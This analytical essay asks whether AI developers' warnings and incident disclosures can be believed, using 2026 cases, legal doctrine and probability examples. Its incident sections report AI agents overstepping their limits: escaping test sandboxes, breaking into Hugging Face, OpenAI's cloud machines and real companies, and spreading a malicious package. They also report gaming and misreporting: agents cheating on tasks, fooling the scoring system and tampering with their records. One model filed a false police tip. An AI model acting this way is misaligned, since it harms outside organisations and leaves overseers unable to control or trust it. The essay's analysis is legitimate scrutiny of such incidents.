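The most obvious gain from admitting danger is that it makes a product seem powerful. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, the columnist Olson (2026) argued that technology leaders had long talked up the dangers of the systems they were selling, and that it had worked: "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." A firm that expects AI to upend its industry may buy early to avoid falling behind. Olson thought warnings about human extinction had by then gone out of fashion and warnings about jobs had replaced them. Five months later, a departing employee brought extinction back into the headlines.

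A company may also gain a reputation for honesty. A *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima said that Anthropic had built one of the largest AI platforms partly by claiming to put responsible development first, a claim it stressed when courting investors. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) called existential risk "unusually cheap" for the company to discuss because it set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

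Such a reputation helps with recruitment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, told the *Journal* that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and many worry about the technology. But the worry that leads people to join a company may also lead them to leave, as it did Coxon after four months.

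The last gain, favourable regulation, is more disputed. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic on X in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Matt Aubin, a technology investigator, described the supposed mechanism to Moneywise: if AI threatens civilisation, people will trust only a few large companies to build it, which shuts out smaller ones. Compliance costs could also shut out smaller companies. Safety tests costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion, but half for one earning $20 million.

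Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes almost the opposite accusation, that the industry uses distant dangers to escape regulation. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, he contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by demanding more research into harms that scientists had already found. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in mind. By September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril says she later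 pushed to weaken much of the Act.

Sacks and Kayser-Bril could both be partly right if large developers welcome rules about hypothetical catastrophes and resist rules about present harms. But the theory is hard to test if both strict and weak rules count as evidence that the companies' plan is working. A critic could make it testable by saying in advance which rules a company hopes to get.

Some of the record fits neither version of the charge well. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, cites the case of OpenAI's Sam Altman. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but left this out when he listed AI's risks to Congress in 2023. A congressional hearing would have been an obvious place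 to use the threat for lobbying.

A company that used fear to win convenient rules would be taking a considerable risk, because alarm can also bring rules that no developer would want. In June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). By September, two members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of new models until a regulator had written rules.

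### Sincere or cynical?

Newport calls the industry's warnings "doom trolling" and argues that executives who think their products might destroy humanity should stop building them and do everything they can to stop others from doing so. Executives who don't believe this are, in Newport's view, frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The argument that companies should stop if they believe their own warnings has some moral force, but it is less useful for working out what the executives believe, because a sincere person could decide to continue. Many people in the industry think that if their company stopped, a less careful one would take the lead. That belief may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for them, but they could still hold it honestly. A company's failure to stop is therefore only weak evidence that its warnings are insincere.

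The critics' best case doesn't require anyone to lie. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably saw how well the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning the strategy in secret. Suppose five of ten new AI companies have founders who are sincerely frightened of the technology. If investors and recruits find those founders more impressive, their companies will grow faster. A few years later, the best-known developers will all be issuing sincere warnings that have also worked as marketing.

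Proof that executives believe their warnings would not answer the critics, because readers also need to know whether the company would have issued the same warnings if the danger had been small.

Newport's own explanation shifted during 2026. In September, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he suggested that the companies pursued their most dangerous projects out of an almost religious belief in superintelligence. He thought they could abandon this work with almost no effect on their projected revenue, and described them as acting "outside market interest". If he is right, commercial motives explain less of their behaviour than his earlier essay implied.

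### Four replies to the critics

Defenders of the companies' sincerity often begin with history. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* points out that researchers were warning about AI in the mid-2000s, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. *If Anyone Builds It* says its writers advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. This history shows that AI companies didn't invent the fear to sell products. It doesn't explain why they repeat the fear today, since a business can adopt an old and sincere idea once it becomes useful.

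Another reply is that if warnings were good marketing, every developer would issue them, yet companies such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek rarely do. But companies often succeed by differing from one another. If one carmaker advertises safety and another advertises speed, the second's silence about crashes doesn't show that the first's advertisements fail. Defenders sometimes add xAI to this list, but its founder, Elon Musk, has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. The comparison does show that warning of danger is not obviously a winning strategy for every company.

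The third reply is that if companies warned of danger to attract investors, their warnings should cluster around fundraising. Defenders note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a very hopeful essay about AI, in October 2024, when the company was seeking money. But one essay can't establish a pattern, and the events of September 2026 seem to count against this reply.

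Coxon resigned on 8 September with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Anthropic was weeks away from an expected share sale that could have valued it at $2 trillion. Many people called Hubinger's post either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

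State of AI thought the blunder more likely. Banks that are about to sell a company's shares try hard to prevent such headlines, and Anthropic issued no corporate response. State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) had reported in June that bankers wanted AI companies to tone down the fear before going public. That is better evidence than the date of any single post, because bankers are paid to know what investors like. But it concerns only investors, and customers or recruits may react differently. Coxon also chose the date of his own resignation, so the coincidence reveals little about Anthropic's plans. A proper test would count a company's warnings each month over several years and compare them with its funding rounds.

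In a response that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei answered complaints about his warnings by saying they are not the main reason the public dislikes AI. He blames a much older distrust of companies and governments, which he thinks a cheerful marketing campaign would not repair. He may well be right, but if the warnings do little damage to public opinion, they also harm Anthropic less, which makes them harder to defend as a sacrifice.

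The fourth reply is that some employees have given up money to issue warnings. This is the best of the replies because outsiders can roughly estimate how much those employees lost.

### Whose interest is at stake?

The people who produce a company's disclosures have different interests. The researchers who designed the blackmail test study misalignment for a living, and a dramatic result can bring them readers, invitations and perhaps a bigger budget, even if the company's sales staff would rather it had stayed private. The finding could therefore be against Anthropic's interest while benefiting the researchers.

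What an alarming paper shows about a company depends on who decided to publish it. If researchers can publish whatever they like, the paper is mostly evidence about them. When executives must approve it, their approval is evidence about the company, which deserves more credit if its sales staff opposed the paper.

The same approach works for individuals. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after a public outcry, and he kept the shares. This doesn't weaken the evidence, because he expected the loss when he refused. He was willing to give up the shares to remain free to criticise OpenAI, and few people would do that for criticisms they thought were false.

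Coxon's sacrifice is harder to interpret. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay six months to receive any shares, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had also attacked OpenAI in his post.

However, Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving, and would have lost them even if he had left silently. By Justice Ginsburg's reasoning in *Williamson*, only the additional harm from speaking should count. That included his prospects in the AI industry, which he said he was quitting anyway. He also gained an audience, as his post had more than 115 million views. But he could have waited two months, collected the shares and then published the same post. His decision not to wait makes him believable, because it suggests that he sincerely thought the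 matter was urgent.

Sincerity supports some of Coxon's claims more than others. He was in a good position to report what his colleagues believed and how they talked. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. He also told the *Journal* that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. That fear and the 2027 claim are forecasts, and giving up money doesn't make him better at forecasting.

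Hubinger gave up nothing so visible, and he still works for Anthropic. In his post, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This implies that Anthropic's technology may become extraordinarily powerful, so critics can reasonably call it marketing. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best, which favours his employer.

Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a plan was not clearly on track. It is difficult to see how this would sell anything. He leads the team that is supposed to produce the plan, so the admission reflects on him as well as on the company. He might have hoped it would win his team more resources, but it looks more like a statement against interest than anything else in the post does. It also describes the present state of his own work, which he is well placed to know.

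Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported a qualification from Hubinger that most headlines left out. He said that existing models posed a "low" risk and that he was worried about future systems able to improve themselves. He cited Anthropic's own risk report in support, and he had been one of two internal reviewers of an earlier one, so his qualification is not independent support for the company's view. The earlier report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

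Whether that qualification went against his interest depends on what he wanted. It would be inconvenient for a researcher seeking attention for extinction risk, because it makes the story less dramatic, but useful to an employee whose company is about to sell shares.

### When a report of low risk is the surprising one

If a developer profits from alarm, a report of low risk may be its real statement against interest. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (again an invented figure) that a new model is dangerous, and hears about the model from one of two developers. The first usually dismisses danger and warns as rarely as the enthusiastic adviser in the earlier example. The second profits from alarm and warns most of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous.

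| Developer | Chance it warns if the model is dangerous | Chance it warns if the model is safe | Reader's belief in danger after a warning | Reader's belief in danger after a report of low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually dismisses danger | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Profits from alarm | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |

The alarmist's warning raises the reader's estimate only from 20% to 28%, but its report of low risk lowers the estimate to 3%. For the dismissive developer, a warning shifts the estimate more than a report of low risk does. A rule of believing admissions of danger and discounting reassurances would therefore misjudge both of the alarmist's messages.

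A reader who decides that a warning was marketing should return to the original 20% rather than conclude that the model is safe. In the wider debate, *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that executives' motives may show how far to trust them, but only evidence about the technology can show how a superintelligent machine would behave.

Real developers don't fit neatly into either row. Anthropic may benefit from alarm when it recruits worried researchers and from reassurance when it sells to banks or reports to regulators. Saying that risk is low would be against its interest only if it benefited more from alarm, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. Its reassurances therefore deserve less confidence than the second row suggests, and its warnings deserve less than the first row suggests.

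A warning from a habitual sceptic avoids some of this difficulty. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. Yet in September 2026 he wrote that agents running unsupervised for days with hacking tools were hazardous, and that companies should stop making them more powerful. Someone who suspects Hubinger of exaggerating can't dismiss Newport for the same reason. But Newport's warning also supported his broader criticism of AI companies, so it was not entirely against his interest.

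The equivalent among developers would be an alarming report from a company that had long played down the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed fears of extinction for years. If Meta had announced during that time that one of its models had tried to escape human control, the announcement would have deserved more attention than a similar one from Anthropic. Meta's later warnings would lose that advantage if the company began to present itself as the careful developer, because it too would then have something to gain from them.

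## Incidents and training mistakes: what disclosing them costs

A real incident burdens a developer whether or not the developer discloses it. After Claude models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also built a program that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a testing environment and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

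A company that kept an incident secret would still have to do much of the same work in response, so that work is a cost of the incident. The cost of disclosure is the additional harm from telling people, and only that cost can make the disclosure a signal. Suppose a break-in costs a company 10 units in repairs and delayed products, and publishing adds 3 units of bad press. Disclosure has cost the company at most 3 units, and less if the news would have come out anyway, but an observer may mistake all 13 for the cost of honesty.

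For an outsider to expose an AI incident, someone has to notice it and then trace it to the right company. If the chance of noticing it is 50% and the chance of then tracing it is 10%, the chance of exposure is 5%. Strangers attack computer systems all the time, so a victim may see an intrusion and never learn that an AI model was responsible.

### Mistakes that leave no trace outside the company

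Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Developers generally try to hide this reasoning from the system that scores the model's responses in training. If the scoring system penalises a model for writing that it will fake a test result, the model may learn to fake the result without writing that it will. Anthropic has admitted that it accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to the scoring system in some of its training.

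Customers could hardly have noticed this mistake, and it had no victim who might complain. The main risk of exposure was a leak by an employee, so a strategic developer would probably have kept quiet. Unlike the blackmail result, the admission didn't make Claude look powerful. It also weakened a kind of evidence that Anthropic depends on, its models' written reasoning. In July 2026, the company relied largely on that reasoning when it tried to establish whether its models had known they were attacking real computers.

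Anthropic gained something from this admission, because specialists admire such admissions and the company wants to hire specialists. Even so, this is probably better evidence of candour than any other disclosure in this section. It is much weaker evidence of how much went wrong, because outsiders can't check how long the error lasted or how much training it affected.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained another admission of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described it as the most serious thing in the report. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people, often poorly vetted by outside vendors, had access to these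 platforms.

Those contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models, or roughly 2,700 each. One of them could have asked a dangerous question and received an answer, but would have recognised this as a failure only if they knew that Anthropic meant the filters to be on. The detection probability was therefore low, though higher than for the exposed reasoning. Anthropic published the error about four months after it ended.

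### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves. Their isolated environments should have kept them off the internet, but from 8 July agents escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of its systems.

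Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first but did not know who was responsible. It cut off the intruder on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation, and a day later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had collected. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

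OpenAI published a day after it found the link, but this speed is weak evidence of candour. Hugging Face already held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI's role would almost certainly have come out anyway, and a purely strategic company would also have published quickly.

The same fact makes the basic story very credible. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, and both companies say the intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems began on 11 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it, so that part of its account can't have come from OpenAI.

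OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, disclosed much that Hugging Face could not have known. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on the package server, using it as a message board. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw activity on the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this decision. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next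 day.

These details hurt OpenAI much more than its confirmation of the break-in, because they show that the company had several chances to prevent it. If the report's statements are read separately, as the Supreme Court read Harris's remarks in *Williamson*, these details come closest to statements against interest. OpenAI added that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board at the time. That statement protects those leaders, so it doesn't gain credibility in the same way.

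Even the damaging details would have been better evidence of candour a few weeks earlier. By late August, lawyers, security consultants and outside researchers had been examining the case, and many employees must have known about the earlier alarms, so the story was much more likely to come out than on 6 July. OpenAI did tell JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw that day, but only privately. If OpenAI had publicly announced then that its agents had taken over one of its servers, when nobody outside was asking, readers could have given it far more credit.

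### The takeover of OpenAI's own systems

The alert that led OpenAI to Hugging Face came from separate events on OpenAI's own computers. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of the machine they were running on, then moved into connected systems.

In another test the same day, agents running on a different internal model found a stolen signing key and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to issue themselves new administrator credentials and eventually gained control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines. They also created public connections that might have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet.

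No outside organisation was a victim of this takeover. Someone scanning the internet might have found the public connections, but would have had no reason to suspect that AI agents had made them. An employee leak was again the most likely way for the story to become public.

OpenAI said it included these events to make its account more complete and because they had triggered the alert that began its response. The second reason reduces the credit it deserves, because it could hardly explain how it had discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in without mentioning the alert. But it could have done so with a vague sentence about unusual activity. Instead, it chose to reveal that its agents had gained control of its cloud machines, and that the model responsible for some of this belonged to the same family as Astra, which it was about to release.

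METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used the message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

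The investigators had good access in some respects. According to the opening of their full report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they noted. However, they could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. They also relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the enormous volume of records, and one of those models had played a minor part in the attack.

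The largest limitation of METR and Redwood's investigation was that it concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. They therefore confirmed much about the break-in at Hugging Face, for which the victim's records were already available. The ignored alarm of 27 June and the takeover of 19 July fell outside that period, so readers depend mostly on OpenAI for both, although CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI hired, helped validate OpenAI's key findings.

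### Break-ins that nobody had traced to Claude

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three among 141,006 test runs, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Anthropic was using.

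In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It broke in and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four test runs involved, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real computers had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that machine to go further into the company's systems. PyPI apparently didn't know who was behind the package until Anthropic got in touch.

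Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July but could reach only two. Neither had noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then extended its search to about 481 million records and reported no further incidents as serious as those four.

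Once Anthropic had told the victims, any of them could have gone public, so publishing three days later, on 30 July, did the company less additional harm than it might seem. Anthropic had earlier chosen to search its records and then to contact organisations that had noticed nothing, and those are the decisions a strategic company might have made differently.

Even those decisions were easier after OpenAI's announcement. Journalists and customers were bound to ask whether other developers had had similar incidents, and Irregular might have checked its own tests. Anthropic's search is still decent evidence of candour, though it would have been much stronger evidence if Anthropic had begun it in June.

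In a related case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, announced on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was supposed to do in 9 of 43 test runs and had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. AISI had held the records from the start and had already revealed the damaging facts, so Anthropic deserves no credit for revealing them, although its analysis may still help to explain them. The announcement was partly against AISI's own interest, because AISI had deliberately given the model access to the internet.

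### The false murder tip

During an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

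The tip was in police records, but the email announcing it went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September. CBS News (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

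That report also described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites.

The police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report the tip. Anthropic didn't know what had happened for the first 72 days, and it messaged the police nine days after finding out, so most of the delay was a failure of monitoring. That should reduce a reader's confidence in how well Anthropic supervises its tests, but it isn't evidence that the company was hiding anything.

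The false tip itself did almost no damage because no detective acted on it. Nearly all the harm to Anthropic came from revealing it. The police rebuked the company and met its representatives, and news sites ran headlines such as *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the event itself did serious harm, and OpenAI's disclosure added little to it.

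A strategic company might still have disclosed the tip if it was afraid enough of the government. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved agencies. If officials had discovered the cases independently, four months after forcing two of its models offline, they might have punished the concealment severely. But the company would have to be very afraid. Suppose disclosure would bring Anthropic a net loss of 4 units, and the chance of exposure was 5%. A strategic company would then disclose only if being found out would bring a total loss of more than 80 units.

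The police have a record of a tip dated 18 July, which supports Anthropic's account, although the link to Claude comes from Anthropic's logs. The other cases are harder to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names readers can't ask the victims whether Anthropic's descriptions are accurate.

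Southern (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension resulted from the problem rather than its disclosure, since a company that had told nobody would have had the same reason to do it. But announcing the suspension made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to restore access before its monitoring had improved.

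The table compares five of these cases.

| Case | Did an outsider notice? | Could an outsider have traced it to the developer? | When the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filters off for contractors | No known report | Only someone who knew the filters should be on | About four months after the error ended |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, from an OpenAI server name | One day after finding the link |
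| Takeover of OpenAI's own systems | No known report | Very unlikely | In detail, about five weeks after the alert |
| Three Claude break-ins | PyPI did, but two victims did not | Unlikely | Six days after finding them |
| False tip to police | No | Unlikely | Eleven days after finding it |

OpenAI published fastest in the case where it had the least choice about disclosing. How quickly a developer discloses is therefore a poor measure of its candour unless readers also consider who else had the evidence.

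### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Hugging Face's records can show what the agents did to its systems, but not what OpenAI had reason to expect. The best public evidence on that question is OpenAI's own report, which describes the alarm on 27 June and the compromised server on 5 July.

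A court would not treat those statements as hearsay if California offered them, because they are the opposing party's own words. OpenAI had outside lawyers working on its response and must have known when it published that a lawsuit was possible. Its account of the missed warnings meets the law's timing condition rather well, because it already tended to expose the company to liability when published, almost three months before California sued.

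It is less clear how much the report added to OpenAI's legal exposure. California could have sued over the break-in with only Hugging Face's account and OpenAI's brief admission of 21 July. It could then have demanded OpenAI's internal records, including the June alarm, through the court.

If an allegation in the complaint rests on a fact known only from OpenAI's report, it results at least partly from disclosure, because the state could make it without first having to obtain the records. Allegations that rest on the damage to Hugging Face result from the break-in. A large penalty would therefore not by itself show that disclosure cost OpenAI a lot of money, since OpenAI might have had to pay most of it because of the attack anyway.

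### The government's actions against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Of the government actions described here, this one appears to have threatened a developer's business most directly, so it matters whether Anthropic's openness caused it.

Disclosure probably did not lead directly to the order. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, relayed press reports that the order followed a test by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. After Fable's release, Amazon's researchers found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from it by rephrasing a question, and took this finding to the White House. Some reports said they had told Anthropic first. On this account, an outsider found and reported the problem.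 Anthropic's disclosures of July to October can't have contributed, since they came later.

A less direct connection is possible. Stan (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that the government had turned Anthropic's own warnings against it. The company had spent months describing the dangers of AI and had at first withheld its most powerful model from the public, which may have made Amazon's report easier for officials to believe.

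Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of models that write secure code. If they were right, the government restricted the company that had warned most loudly but did not restrict a competitor whose model had the same ability, as one would expect if warnings lead to punishment.

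But the government already had another quarrel with Anthropic, one that did not involve any admission about how the company's models behaved. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over which military uses of Claude the company would permit. When the June order came, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have cut ties with the company.

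Anthropic was therefore unusually vocal about danger and unusually unpopular with the government, so we can't tell from the June order which mattered more. A more informative case would be a developer that had published similar warnings but was on good terms with officials.

### Are open developers punished while silent ones escape?

People who defend Anthropic's disclosures often complain that the press attacks the company for publishing problems that other companies keep to themselves. They are partly right. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and the public has heard far more about some of those companies than others. The false murder tip also brought Anthropic a week of bad headlines, which it would almost certainly have avoided by staying silent.

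Openness also earns praise. A commentator for the technology publisher O'Reilly strongly commended Anthropic for revealing that, in tests, its models sometimes tried to report their users' wrongdoing, and thought most other developers would have preferred to keep quiet. Such praise offsets some of the harm a developer suffers from disclosure, though it is hard to compare with the damage done by a headline.

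The harshest consequences described here had causes other than voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face discovered the break-in that led to California's lawsuit, Amazon reportedly set off the June restrictions, and the Pentagon acted after a dispute over military uses. The incidents that Anthropic found and reported itself drew mainly criticism. On this evidence, governments have punished developers more for what outsiders uncovered than for what they volunteered.

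That comparison omits every developer that has successfully hidden an incident, and these are the companies the complaint is about. Suppose ten developers each have a similar incident. Five publish it and lose 3 units each. The other five hide it, but one is exposed and loses 12. The five that hid their incidents lost an average of 2.4 units each, less than the five that published. But observers would see only the six companies whose incidents became public. Because the exposed company lost four times as much as each of the others, they might conclude that companies do better by disclosing.

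The complaint may therefore be correct even though every concealment that comes to light ends badly. If it is, disclosing was not the strategic choice, which makes it better evidence of candour. Admirers of Anthropic's openness sometimes argue that the company suffers for it and that the public should reward it more. But a large reward would weaken that evidence, as it could for factories that report their own violations.

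METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. This would make concealment riskier. In the example, if investigators exposed two of the five silent companies instead of one, hiding an incident would lose a company 4.8 units on average, and a purely strategic developer would do better to publish. The public would then hear about more incidents, but each disclosure would be weaker evidence that the company was candid.

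## Admissions that the law requires

Anthropic could have kept quiet about the false murder tip. It had much less choice about the admissions in its share prospectus, because US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about the main risks. Some states have also begun to require large AI developers to report serious incidents.

A legal duty to disclose increases the penalty for concealment, which was L in the earlier model. In that model's first case, a strategic developer kept quiet because disclosing meant a net loss of 8 units and concealing meant an expected loss of only 3. If fines and lawsuits raised L from 20 to 100, the expected loss from concealing would rise to 11, and the same developer would disclose.

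When a company obeys a well-enforced disclosure law, readers learn little about how candid it would be without the law. But the same penalties usually apply to false statements too, so readers have an extra reason to believe what the company says, including the parts that don't embarrass it.

A legal duty to report also makes a developer's silence stronger evidence that it has had no serious incident. Suppose 20% of developers know that they have had one. If only one in ten of those would report it voluntarily, silence lowers the chance that a developer has had an incident from 20% to just 18%. If a legal duty makes nine in ten report, silence lowers it to about 2%. This holds only for incidents that the duty covers and the developer has noticed.

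### What a prospectus must contain

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The main penalty comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Investors can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even if it was honest and careful, but its directors and banks can defend themselves by proving that they were, which gives them a reason to check the document before the sale.

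Someone who sincerely makes a statement against interest may still be mistaken. Section 11 partly addresses this weakness by making companies pay for honest errors, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes. But even under threat of a penalty, a company can't reliably check something that nobody can yet measure well, such as whether a model has hidden aims.

Investors' claims for damages can be very large. Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If it had hidden a break-in and the share price had fallen to $63 when the news came out, buyers could have claimed up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. Anyone who wilfully lies in a registration statement can also go to prison.

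The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus. Anthropic submitted a draft to the SEC for confidential review in June but still had to print on the cover that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### Why companies warn investors so much

Investors can sue a company that omits a serious risk but have little reason to sue one that lists too many, so lawyers add warnings freely.

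Warnings also protect a company's optimistic forecasts. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts dismiss claims about a forecast if the same document gave specific warnings of what might go wrong. In the late 1980s, investors bought bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but warned that the casino had no operating history and might be unable to pay them. Bondholders sued when the casino earned too little. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993) because the warnings were so thorough that the forecast could not have misled a reasonable investor. The court added that a blanket warning that the investment was risky would ordinarily not have been enough.

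Anthropic predicted in its prospectus that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". If the business disappoints investors, the warnings elsewhere in the document will help Anthropic's lawyers. Such warnings serve the company's interest, so they can't gain credibility as statements against interest.

In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a similar protection for forecasts, known as a safe harbour. It excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic would have to rely on the courts' doctrine for this prospectus. The safe harbour can cover forecasts in Anthropic's later reports, so those will probably contain plenty of warnings too.

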